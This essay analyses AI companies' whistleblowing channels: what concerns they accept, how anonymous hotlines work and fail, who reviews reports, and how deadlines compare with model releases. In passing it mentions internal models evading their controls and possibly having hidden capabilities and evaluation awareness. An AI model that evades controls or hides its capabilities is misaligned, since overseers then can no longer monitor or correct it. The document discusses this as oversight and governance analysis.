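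Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The RSP lets Anthropic pause whenever it chooses, so an employee who thought the company had ended the pause too early would probably have no breach to report unless one of the two situations applied.

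### Three sample concerns

The effect of these rules is easier to see with examples. Suppose a researcher believes one of the following:

- **Skipped test:** the company skipped a required test for dangerous capabilities.
- **Weak test:** the company ran the test, but it is too weak to detect the danger.
- **Reckless decision:** the company followed every rule, but its decision to train the next model is reckless.

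OpenAI accepts a report of a skipped test on either of its two tracks, depending on whether someone broke the rules intentionally. Whether Anthropic accepts one depends on what its RSP requires. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It must document capability and alignment evaluations for every model that a Risk Report covers, so omitting them altogether would be a breach, but skipping one of several tests might not be. According to its late-2025 answers, xAI would accept the report only if skipping the test broke a law. Skipping a test can violate SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

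A concern about a weak test also fits OpenAI's safety track, which covers gaps in red-teaming and launch processes, but it is much harder to fit within Anthropic's. In its 2024 review, Anthropic counted weak testing as a failure to meet the full letter of the RSP, because some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company then replaced some of its specific testing rules with general ones. It now promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, so the researcher would have to argue that the effort was not significant.

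The argument is even harder to make when the company has already disclosed the weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might be aware of evaluations more often, than the company believes. A researcher who reported the same weakness would be repeating a published caveat. A better route may be the internal feedback that Anthropic collects on each Risk Report, which focuses on weaknesses in method. That feedback goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. However, the RSP does not promise anonymity to people who give it.

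A reckless decision is the hardest case, and a realistic one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he considered irresponsible development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Cutting corners sometimes means breaking rules, but a company can race without breaking any.

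OpenAI's definition is broad enough to include this concern, although none of its seven examples mentions a decision to train a model. OpenAI also asks staff to consider whether a decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it, and says that if it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Its reviewers try to establish whether the right people are deciding with enough information, so a reckless decision by well-informed executives could pass that test. Staff in Ireland may have a stronger case, because OpenAI's appendix for Ireland adds gross negligence and actions that endanger health or safety to the wrongdoing they can report.

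Anthropic's published channel has no clear place for a concern that the company should stop building AI, unless a duty to delay applies. The decision to stop depends on the judgment of the company's leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. An employee who has already reached that conclusion can say so in the general forum, but cannot cite a rule.

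| Company | Skipped test | Weak test | Reckless decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted, as misconduct or a safety concern | Accepted as a safety concern | Accepted as a safety concern, but reviewers may treat it as mere disagreement |
| Anthropic (published policy) | Accepted if the RSP required the test | No clear place; feedback on Risk Reports is an alternative | No clear place; the general forum is an alternative |
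| Google DeepMind (survey answers) | Accepted | Accepted if credible | Accepted if credible |
| xAI (survey answers) | Accepted only if it broke a law | No clear place | No clear place |

### Should a channel accept concerns that break no rule?

One reason for a narrow scope is that investigators need a standard to judge against. If an employee reports a breach of the RSP, the investigator can compare what Anthropic did with what it promised and reach a finding. It is much harder to find that a decision to train a model was reckless when experts disagree about the risk, and Anthropic observes that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment. A manager who makes a difficult decision honestly also should not face a misconduct inquiry because a colleague would have decided differently. A channel open to every disagreement might also receive many reports that repeat arguments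 already rejected in meetings.

Catastrophic risks often arise before any rule covers them. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. It revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and conceded that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is understandable in a new field, but the people closest to a model may see a danger that the rules do not yet describe, and a channel that accepts only reports of broken rules will be least useful to them.

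This reply seems stronger than the case for a narrow scope, which is mainly an objection to treating every report as an accusation. A company can accept a concern without accusing anyone, as OpenAI does on its safety track. But a researcher who reports something that breaks no rule gets a review rather than an investigation, so OpenAI's broader scope does little good if the reviewers defer to whoever made the decision under review.

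## How anonymous reporting works and when it fails

A researcher who reports a concern anonymously has to trust both the employer and the vendor that runs its hotline. Anthropic uses NAVEX, according to AIWI, and NAVEX's main hotline product is EthicsPoint. OpenAI's supplier is almost certainly the German company EQS Group, which sells a product called EQS Integrity Line and owns the web domain that OpenAI's Integrity Line uses. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that its policy did not provide for anonymous reporting, though it may have changed the policy since.

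### From the web form to the case manager

Suppose a researcher learns that a manager skipped a required test for dangerous capabilities. The researcher can report this on EthicsPoint by filling in a web form or by phoning a call centre, where an interviewer types the answers into the same system. The researcher then receives a random number called a report key and chooses a password, according to NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions*. Anyone who loses the key or password has to file a new report and mention the old one.

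The platform makes the report available to a few people at the company, chosen according to the type of violation and where it happened. It doesn't notify anyone the report names as implicated or give them access. This safeguard works only if the reporter names the right people. If one of the recipients quietly approved skipping the test and the researcher doesn't know it, that person will still be able to read the report.

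The case manager can post questions, which the researcher reads and answers by logging in with the key and password. This two-way mailbox is essential for anonymous reports, but it often goes unread. NAVEX's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* warns that a reporter who checks back and finds no reply is far less likely to return. Some employers therefore let reporters give the vendor an email address. The vendor alerts them when the company replies, without passing the address on. It then has a record that could link the reporter to the report, unless the reporter uses a throwaway address.

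EQS Integrity Line works in much the same way. EQS Group's *Whistleblowing Software for Secure Reporting and Case Management* lists a web portal, a telephone hotline, a mobile app and software that can transcribe voice recordings. OpenAI accepts both oral and written anonymous reports. A written report is safer for someone whose colleagues might recognise their voice.

Both vendors say they discard technical traces. NAVEX says it keeps no connection logs with IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. NAVEX's *What does the whistleblowing process really look like?* adds that the company removes metadata from uploaded files, which would include hidden details such as a document author's name. EQS Group's *Whistleblowing hotline* says that EQS stores no IP addresses, locations or device details. The employer still sees the text of the report, the attachments and any later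 messages.

A file's visible content can help identify who sent it, even after the metadata is removed. A screenshot may show a username or a version of a document that only one team received. Georgia Tech's *Taking a Closer Look at EthicsPoint* (2018) told staff to remove personal information from files before uploading them, which is still good advice.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI promises that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity," and Anthropic says that it cannot unmask an anonymous reporter. Both promises are believable as descriptions of what the platform passes on, but a company can identify a reporter without the platform's help.

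The promises also depend on the vendor. A web server must receive a visitor's IP address to send a page back, so "no logs" means the vendor chooses not to keep it. In answers published for reporters, EthicsPoint says it is "contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity". That commitment is useful, but a reporter would have trouble finding out if the vendor had broken it.

OpenAI's terms vary by country. For staff in the European Union, OpenAI also promises to keep confidential any information that could directly or indirectly reveal a reporter's identity. In South Korea, OpenAI says it may need to confirm the identity of a person who reports workplace or sexual harassment.

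### Work devices and access logs

An employer that monitors its network can usually see that a company laptop connected to a hotline's website and when, even if encryption hides what the employee wrote. Monitoring software on the laptop may capture the text too. EthicsPoint's published answers include the question of whether a company computer's record of visited websites would identify the person who made a report. EthicsPoint replies that it keeps no such logs, but the question was about the employer's logs.

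NAVEX recommends using a device that is not connected to the company's intranet. Staff can easily miss this advice if they follow a link from an internal document. One of the links in OpenAI's policy appears to be a short internal address, which normally works only on a company's own network and passes through a company server that could record who clicked. There is no evidence that OpenAI uses such records to identify people who file reports, but opening the public address at home avoids the problem.

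The researcher can safely write the report at home but may break OpenAI's rules by moving the evidence to a home computer. The company lists taking its documents outside its IT system as theft, unless the law protects the act, and treats removing internal information as a security violation.

The company also has records of who opened which files. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarised a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team feeds news articles about internal matters into a version of ChatGPT with access to company documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or conversations containing the leaked information and lists who had access to them. The report concerned leaks to the press, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The same method would work on the text of a hotline report,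 and the vendor's protections would not prevent it.

### Writing style

Language models have become much better at identifying people from their writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of their writers had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 saw one review at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and correctly named the writer of 55% of them. In a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it a list of 3,672 possible names raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%.

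In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave human researchers and models anonymised scientific text and a few candidate authors. The researchers picked the right author 11% of the time and the models 42%. AI safety researchers are much like the scientists who wrote those texts, since many of them publish papers and argue about technical work in writing. An employer trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report would also have a short list of candidates and years of internal messages to compare with the report.

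The risk of being identified is lower for people who have written little in public. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, compared with 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. An engineer who has never published may therefore be harder to identify, but Desai and colleagues gave the models no writing samples, which an employer could provide. Mentioning one's own work is especially risky. In a separate set of public reviews, the model named 80% of reviewers who cited their own papers and 17% of those who did not.

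Reporters can ask an AI model to rewrite the text. When Desai and colleagues did this with a smaller set of private reviews, the accuracy of two other models fell from about 41% to about 15%. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a more targeted method, in which a system works out which features give the author away and uses that reasoning to guide the rewriting. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) presents a rewriting tool designed for whistleblowers. An employee of an AI company should not use the employer's own chatbot for this, because the draft would go to the employer's servers.

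Rewriting a report hides the reporter's writing style better than it hides identifying details in the content. A report with no names can still point to the reporter if it describes something that only a few people saw. EQS offers automatic removal of personal data from reports, but *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical questions.

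### How suspicion narrows

If *n* people knew the facts in a report and each is equally likely to have sent it, a manager who guesses the reporter has a 1/*n* chance of being right. Privacy researchers call a related guarantee *k*-anonymity. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) defines it as a candidate set that nobody can reduce to fewer than *k* people.

In practice, some people are much likelier candidates than others. Give each person *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* for how likely they seem to have made the report. Person *i*'s share of the suspicion is then:

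*w<sub>i</sub>* / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>*)

Suppose 12 people knew about the skipped test and three of them had objected in a meeting. If the manager suspected everyone equally, the probability assigned to each person would be 1/12, or about 8%. If the manager instead thinks each objector is 8 times as likely to have reported as each of the other nine, the weights add up to 3 × 8 + 9 × 1 = 33. Each objector's probability is then 8/33, or about 24%, and each of the others has a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. An objector who considered only the size of the group would therefore underestimate the manager's suspicion.

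Any further clue multiplies the weights. If the writing style multiplies one objector's weight by 5, that weight rises to 40 and the total to 65, so that person's share is about 62%. A clue in the report can also rule people out, as in the third case below.

| Invented case | Each person who objected | Each other person |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people knew and nobody had objected | – | 8% |
| 12 knew and 3 had objected | 24% | 3% |
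| The report contains a detail that only 4 people knew, 2 of whom had objected | 44% | 6% |
| 200 knew and 3 had objected | 4% | 0.5% |

The weights are guesses, and the manager may be wrong. In the second case, the manager places 73% of the suspicion on the three objectors, even if one of the nine quiet colleagues sent the report. Anyone who objects openly can therefore suffer for someone else's report.

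This is a problem for OpenAI's preference for ordinary discussion. An employee who raises a concern in discussion, fails to persuade anyone and then reports it to the Integrity Line is already one of the most likely suspects, so anonymity protects them less than it protects someone who hadn't spoken up.

Anonymous reporters are harder to identify when more employees have access to the information they report. Anthropic must show its unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so an objection to something in one of them could have come from any of those people. If only the testing team knows that a test was skipped, whoever reports it is much easier to identify.

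### Detail makes a report useful and its author easier to find

The details that make an anonymous report easy to check can also reveal who wrote it. A report that says "The company skipped a required test" doesn't identify the reporter, but an investigator can do little with it. An investigator could easily check a report that says "Nobody ran the pathogen test on the final version of the model, and the results in the launch document come from the previous one," but there may be only four people who knew enough to write it.

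Vague reports often fail. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague, and NAVEX describes cases that a company closes after a month for "lack of sufficient information to proceed". NAVEX also says that complete anonymity can make an investigation nearly impossible if nobody else witnessed the conduct.

The two-way mailbox makes the trade-off easier to manage because the researcher can begin with a general description, see whether the case manager asks sensible questions, and add details gradually. But each answer may narrow down who the reporter could be, and the researcher can't take it back. NAVEX also suggests inviting reporters to identify themselves to the investigators alone, which turns an anonymous report into a confidential one. It adds that good investigators warn these reporters that colleagues may still guess who they are.

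The investigation can also reveal who made the report. In a misconduct case, OpenAI's investigators gather documents and interview the people involved. If someone reports a skipped test and the investigators ask only for that test's records, the team will know what was reported. Asking for the records of every test on that model would take longer but reveal less.

Anthropic tells people who file reports to leave out sensitive code and protected technical details. This is reasonable because the report passes through an outside vendor, and a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model. But if a researcher believes a safeguard doesn't work, the code that fails may be their best evidence.

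One solution is for the reporter to say where the evidence is and let the investigator retrieve it. This works only if the investigator can access the file, has the expertise to understand it, and gets to it before anyone changes or deletes it. Naming the location can also help identify the reporter. If only three people have opened the file in the past month, anyone who sees the access log can narrow the search to them.

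### What "verifiably anonymous" would require

The 2024 open letter called for a "verifiably anonymous" process. This most naturally means that staff should be able to check that the system protects them, rather than having to trust the company. A strong privacy policy alone does not meet that standard.

EQS says its protections are "independently verifiable". The accounting firm PwC audits the platform every year under a recognised assurance standard, and EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline* also mentions regular external penetration tests. These checks are better than an unsupported promise, but the reporter still has to trust the auditor and assume that nothing has changed since the last audit.

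EQS also says that it can never access a customer's reports. Yet its platform offers AI features that transcribe recordings and summarise cases, which normally requires readable audio or text. EQS's claim could still be true, depending on where the software runs and who holds the encryption keys. Customers can switch the AI features on or off, and a reporter can't tell from the web form which they have chosen.

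Open-source submission systems let outsiders inspect the code. The best known is SecureDrop. *The New Yorker* first used it in 2013 under the name Strongbox, and *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* later adopted it. Sources connect through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers so that the receiving server never receives the sender's IP address. Barcelona's city council and Italy's anti-corruption authority have used GlobaLeaks, a similar system that organisations can use for their own reporting channels.

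Tor protects reporters more than published code does. A reporter can't easily confirm that a server is running the code its owner has published, but Tor keeps the server from receiving the reporter's IP address. An AI company could offer such a system without much difficulty. Writing style or rare details in a report could still identify the reporter, and using Tor on a work laptop could attract attention.

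Anonymous credentials solve a different problem. The recipient of an anonymous report usually can't tell whether it came from an employee, a competitor or a prankster, which gives a sceptical executive an easy reason to dismiss it. With a credential, an employee can prove that they work for the company without revealing who they are. A simple version works as follows:

1. The employee's device creates a random token and hides it mathematically.
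2. The company checks that the person is an employee and signs the hidden token without seeing it.
3. The device removes the disguise, leaving a token with a valid signature.
4. The employee attaches the token to a report. The recipient can confirm that the company signed it but can't match it to the person who asked for the signature.

Related methods are already in everyday use. The messaging app Signal uses anonymous credentials to check that people belong to a group without storing a readable list of its members. Apple and Cloudflare use tokens that let a device prove to a website that it has passed a check without identifying its owner.

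For a hotline, the company would have to issue tokens to all staff automatically, because asking for one would look suspicious. The tokens also shouldn't be too specific. A token that proves the sender is on the safety team makes a report more credible than one that proves only employment, but it narrows the possible senders from the whole company to one team.

Escrow is meant for people who are afraid to be the first to speak. An outside organisation holds a sealed report and releases it only when a second person reports the same problem. Callisto, an American non-profit, introduced such a system for college students in 2015. A student could record a sexual assault and choose to have the report released only if somebody else named the same attacker.

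In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, an account of a project by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab and the whistleblowing non-profit Psst, Trapp argues that reporting platforms usually leave people isolated, with no way to raise an issue together. Escrow addresses that isolation. A second account makes a concern harder to dismiss, and having a second reporter may make it harder for the company to punish either one as a troublemaker. But it doesn't make either person more anonymous. If the manager knows that two of the 12 people reported, the average suspicion per person doubles from 1/12 to 1/6.

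Matching reports would be harder for AI safety than for assault. Callisto could match them by the identity of the accused, but two researchers may describe the same weakness in a model in very different terms. Matching by the name of the model would group unrelated complaints. Waiting for a match could also be dangerous when only one person has noticed the problem and the model launches in a week. An escrow for catastrophic risk would therefore need to let the first reporter send the report at any time, without a match.

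## Who reviews a report and what they can decide

An anonymous report achieves something only if someone at the company reads it, works out whether it is right, and then changes something or persuades someone else to. At OpenAI, the Compliance team usually reads reports first. At Anthropic, the default first reader is the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who also approves model releases.

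### Misconduct reports at OpenAI

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case. If the allegation is credible, the lead investigator typically comes from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator determines whether anyone broke a law or a company policy.

The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". A manager therefore has a say in what happens after the investigator establishes the facts. This is normal for a junior employee's expenses claim, but more awkward if a vice-president cancelled a safety test, because the appropriate manager may be the executive who wanted the model released on time. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee,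 depending on how serious the allegation is, but does not commit to doing so.

Barring extenuating circumstances, OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days of the report and again when it has resolved the matter. For some complaints, such as harassment and retaliation, it may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes, but it does not name AI safety among these complaints.

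### Safety concerns at OpenAI

Compliance also leads the review of AI safety concerns. OpenAI has it check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether the decision is good. Compliance and experts on the subject can end the review if they decide that the concern is about a business or policy decision that already involves the right people. Or they can escalate the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises OpenAI's leaders on dangerous capabilities), or to the Safety and Security Committee (a group of directors). OpenAI publishes no criteria for choosing among these three, and it does not let the reporter choose.

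This test works well when information has failed to reach the top. If executives are about to approve a model because they believe a pathogen test went well, and a researcher reports that nobody ran it, the review could solve the problem in a day. The test helps much less when executives know about the danger and accept it. In the October 2026 commentary on the firings at OpenAI, Koch recalls that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a race towards AI systems that nobody can monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its technical paper describes as harder to monitor. There is no sign that anyone used the Integrity Line to object, but if someone had, a reviewer could have correctly replied that the decision-makers already knew, and closed the case without asking whether the release was wise.

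OpenAI does not treat this review as a formal investigation, so the review also lacks most of the procedures used in misconduct cases. Only the misconduct rules include the two-day acknowledgement, the 30-day update, the conflict check and the promise to handle reports independently. OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when a safety review is over, but sets no deadline for doing so.

Researchers get an investigation and a deadline if they report that a colleague intentionally broke a safety policy, but not if they report only that the model seems dangerous. Staff who want a quick response therefore have a reason to accuse someone, which the separate safety track should help them avoid.

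OpenAI says it treats safety concerns differently because judging them takes a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. Both reasons are sound within limits. An investigator who is good at tracing payments may not know whether a model's low score on a biology test reflects a real limit or a weak test. A formal inquiry could also discourage the "rigorous debate" that OpenAI called essential to safety when it announced the revised policy.

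However, neither reason explains the missing deadlines, since a company can promise an answer within ten days without treating anyone as a suspect. Needing context is a good reason to consult experts, but they don't have to come from the team whose work is in question. AIWI found it unclear whether OpenAI's experts come from inside or outside the company. If they all work at OpenAI, the few people who understand a problem may include those who built or tested the model.

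### Reports of a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic's published process is narrower than OpenAI's, but it sends reports to someone with more power. An anonymous report goes through a case manager to the Responsible Scaling Officer. When AIWI reviewed the process in December 2025, the officer was Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder. Anthropic's current policy also requires other reporting options for staff, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer.

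Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate action if it substantiates the report, and document the report and its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, including unsubstantiated ones. This is an advantage over OpenAI's policy, because a director might notice that the company had dismissed three reports about the same model. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may also tell the public.

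But the early notice depends on the officer's finding, so if the officer wrongly rejects a report about an urgent danger, the board may not hear of it until the next quarterly update. Anthropic also does not define "promptly" in days.

The larger difficulty is that the Responsible Scaling Officer's jobs conflict. The officer is responsible for implementing the policy, interprets it, approves model development and deployment decisions, and receives reports that the company has broken the policy. Together, the officer and the chief executive make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. If a researcher reports that Anthropic approved a model after inadequate testing, the officer has to judge their own approval, using their own interpretation of the policy.

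Anthropic partly addresses this. Under the December 2025 version of its reporting policy, reports about the officer's own behaviour went to the company's President. Anthropic now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy that at least one recipient of such a report will be a board member. But it can be hard to decide which reports qualify. The officer is responsible for the whole policy, so almost any breach could reflect badly on them, yet someone who reports that the testing team skipped a test is accusing only that team. A reporter who doesn't know who approved the omission could easily send the report to the wrong person.

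The President is also fairly close to the decisions in question. Daniela Amodei, who was President when Anthropic published the policy, was also on the board and is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An executive who sits on the board could satisfy the wording of the newer rule without adding much independence.

Anthropic's arrangement has practical advantages. The officer knows the policy better than almost anyone and can order a missing test right away, whereas an independent reviewer might only be able to recommend one. An honest officer who has overlooked something will probably correct it faster than a committee would. The arrangement is weakest when the officer has already considered the problem and still thinks it is acceptable.

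### Reviewers who answer to the decision-makers

Reviewers can have a conflict of interest without being dishonest. Someone who sat through the launch meetings has already heard the arguments for releasing the model and may have found them persuasive. They will have to keep working with the same team after the review, and they may own shares that would gain value if the release succeeds. The drawbacks of a delay are also obvious and immediate, while the danger of releasing the model is uncertain.

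The conflict of interest is also wider than in a typical fraud case. When a company plans to release a model that some of its staff consider dangerous, most of its leaders may have agreed to the plan and stand to gain from it, so removing the accused person from the case may not produce an impartial reviewer.

OpenAI's policy does not define a conflict of interest, so its conflict check may miss the most important conflicts, even in misconduct cases. For example, it may catch an investigator who is the subject of a complaint but overlook one whose boss is the subject. For staff in the European Union, OpenAI designates Compliance as the "impartial function" that EU law requires. Knowing who can appoint or dismiss the head of Compliance would be a better guide to its impartiality than this designation, but OpenAI does not disclose that.

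Other companies also rely on internal departments. In the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 survey, at least three companies named their compliance or legal department among those with primary responsibility for whistleblowing. At least two of them also named the board or its audit committee. Board responsibility helps, but directors generally depend on the same departments to tell them what reports have come in.

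Anthropic applies much stricter standards to the outside organisations that it asks to review its Risk Reports. The organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting chain cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people can have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic also looks for reviewers whose incentives make them likely to be candid. A senior executive with shares in Anthropic would fail these tests, yet the company lets such an executive review reports that it has broken its policy. The comparison is a little unfair, since an internal channel needs some internal staff to run it, but it shows that Anthropic is able to write strict rules against conflicts of interest.

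About once a year, an outside organisation also checks whether Anthropic has kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This check could reveal that the company ignored reports or failed to update the board. It does not cover "substantive outcomes", so it would not normally reveal that the officer investigated a report properly but came to the wrong conclusion.

### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's policies

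AIWI compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU Whistleblower Directive and with best-practice principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. AIWI identified seven main problems that it thought would discourage well-informed staff from using the channel. In a preliminary review of the January 2026 version, it found improvements on some of them.

| Problem in the 2024 policy | After the January 2026 revision |
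|---|---|
| The Legal team controls the process | Compliance coordinates it, but its independence from Legal, HR and executives is unclear |
| No independent oversight | No details of any, and no commitment to report regularly to the board |
| No monitoring and no published results | No change |
| No commitment to keep reporters informed | Deadlines for misconduct reports, and notice when a safety review ends |
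| Doubt about whether staff can enforce the company's promises | No change |
| Confusion about what to report and to whom | A separate category and review path for safety concerns |
| No rules on who can learn a reporter's identity | A consent rule, but only for staff in the EU |

AIWI counted 8 of the 13 recommendations as at least partly addressed, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical: the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns, and the new commitments on communication.

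The score is probably a little generous on the last of these, because AIWI praises the two-day and 30-day deadlines without mentioning that OpenAI promises them only for misconduct. The count of eight is also rough, because it treats recommendations that OpenAI addressed only in part the same as those it addressed substantially.

AIWI found no way for a reporter to appeal the outcome or take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee. This is probably the most serious gap. If Compliance closes a safety concern, the reporter can file it again, but the same team will receive it. An appeal to different people would give the reporter some protection against a single bad judgment.

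OpenAI also doesn't explicitly commit in its policy to three things that AIWI looked for under California's SB 53: monthly updates to the reporter, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and a separate route for cases that involve senior leaders. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do all three in practice. The law requires OpenAI to do the first two whether or not the policy mentions them, so omitting them mainly leaves staff uninformed. But OpenAI's channel accepts many concerns that SB 53 doesn't cover, and for those neither the law nor the company guarantees the reporter a monthly update.

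AIWI assessed the wording of the policies, so its review cannot show how Compliance treats a real report. AIWI also warned against concluding that OpenAI's system was worse than its competitors', because none of them had published a policy at the time of the original assessment.

### Who can delay a release

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that the people reviewing a report can delay a release during the review. At OpenAI, Compliance can at most escalate a concern. Anthropic promises "corrective action", which could include a delay, but only after it substantiates a report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can withhold approval from a model, but that power comes with the officer's role in deployment decisions, so an executive who receives a report in the officer's place would not necessarily have it.

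In 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee that year. In October 2025, Delaware's Attorney General published the terms on which the state would not object to OpenAI's restructuring. Under those terms, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release (Delaware News, 2025). The committee can therefore act on concerns that involve no broken rule, which ordinary investigations are least suited to handle.

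Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist who chairs the committee, told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases". A request is weaker than the order that the Delaware terms allow, though Kolter may have been speaking loosely. He declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, so outsiders cannot tell how willing it is to use its power.

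The directors also have better incentives than most other reviewers. When directors of OpenAI's new for-profit company decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls this the most important concession OpenAI made to the state attorneys general. The committee belongs to the non-profit, and its chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, which adds some distance from commercial pressure.

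The weak point is how reports reach the committee. OpenAI's leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, so it learns largely from people who want its approval. A report from the Integrity Line could be a valuable independent source, but Compliance and its experts decide whether to send it to the committee, send it to senior leadership, or close it. If they send it to senior leadership, a concern about an executive's decision may go straight to that executive.

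Anthropic's board has a narrower role. It normally receives a Risk Report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve going ahead only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create. A concern that reached the board before such a vote could influence the decision, but Anthropic does not promise to deliver it in time.

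### A report made 14 days before a release

A report about a model may be most useful in the days before release, when delaying the release would still prevent the harm. Suppose a researcher reports a serious danger on day 0 and the company plans to release the model on day 14. The table compares the planned release date with the latest date for each response, counting a month as about 30 days and a quarter as about 91. Each legal deadline applies only if the law covers the report.

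| Response | Latest date | Compared with the release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI acknowledges a misconduct report | Day 2 to 4, depending on weekends (a target) | 10 to 12 days before |
| OpenAI updates the reporter on a misconduct case | Day 30 | 16 days after |
| OpenAI finishes reviewing a safety concern | None given | Could be before or after |
| Anthropic finishes investigating a suspected breach | None given; it must investigate "promptly" | Could be before or after |
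| Anthropic gives its board a quarterly update | About day 91 | Up to 77 days after |
| California: first monthly update to the reporter | About day 30 | About 16 days after |
| California: quarterly report to officers and directors | About day 91 | Up to 77 days after |
| EU: acknowledgement | Day 7 | 7 days before |
| EU: feedback to the reporter | About day 98 | About 84 days after |

The only deadlines before the release are for acknowledgements, from which the researcher learns that the report has arrived but not whether anyone agrees with it. The deadlines for a substantive response all come after the release, so a company could release the model on schedule, send its first update more than two weeks later, and still meet all of these deadlines.

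A quarterly board update might come early enough. If updates come every 91 days and the report is equally likely to arrive on any day in the cycle, the chance of an update within the next 14 days is 14/91, or about 15%. Even then, the directors would have to notice one report among the others and act on it before the release.

These are outer limits, and a company can move much faster. Compliance could read the report, call an expert and reach the Safety and Security Committee within a day. Nothing in OpenAI's policy prevents this, and a sensible compliance officer would probably treat a credible warning about a pathogen as an emergency. But the speed of every step would depend on someone judging the matter urgent, and the researcher would have no right to demand a faster review.

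Reporting earlier would not guarantee a decision before the release. If the researcher filed a misconduct report 40 days before the release, the 30-day update would arrive in time, but OpenAI could use it to say that the investigation was continuing. Staff often cannot report earlier anyway, because the final version of a model may not exist until shortly before its release.

A late answer still has some value because OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on servers they control, so they can add safeguards or withdraw a model after release. But they cannot take back dangerous instructions that a user has already copied.

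Some dangers have to be addressed before a model is released. Transformer points out that catastrophic risks could emerge long before then, while the company is using the model internally. If an employee finds that an internal model is evading its controls, the danger has already begun. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly. Neither company has published a shorter deadline for answering an employee who makes the same discovery.

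Anthropic's current pause on the general release of new advanced models gives its staff more time to raise concerns about them. Eadicicco writes that Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, and there is no indication that a report through the company's reporting channel prompted it. A chief executive can stop a model's release without any special procedure. If the chief executive doesn't share an employee's concern, the employee has to rely on the reviewers, who may not finish reviewing the report before the model is released.

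## Retaliation and the decision whether to report

An employee whose report stops the release of a dangerous model mostly benefits other people. But the employee bears the risk of reporting, and may lose their job and a large amount of stock if the company works out who sent the report and retaliates.

### What an employee weighs

An employee deciding whether to report a concern has to estimate how likely the report is to change anything, how likely the company is to identify them, and how much they would lose if it punished them. Nobody can know these things precisely.

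Suppose a researcher puts the chance of being identified at 25%, the chance of punishment once identified at 20%, and the loss at $2 million. The expected loss is:

0.25 × 0.20 × $2,000,000 = $100,000

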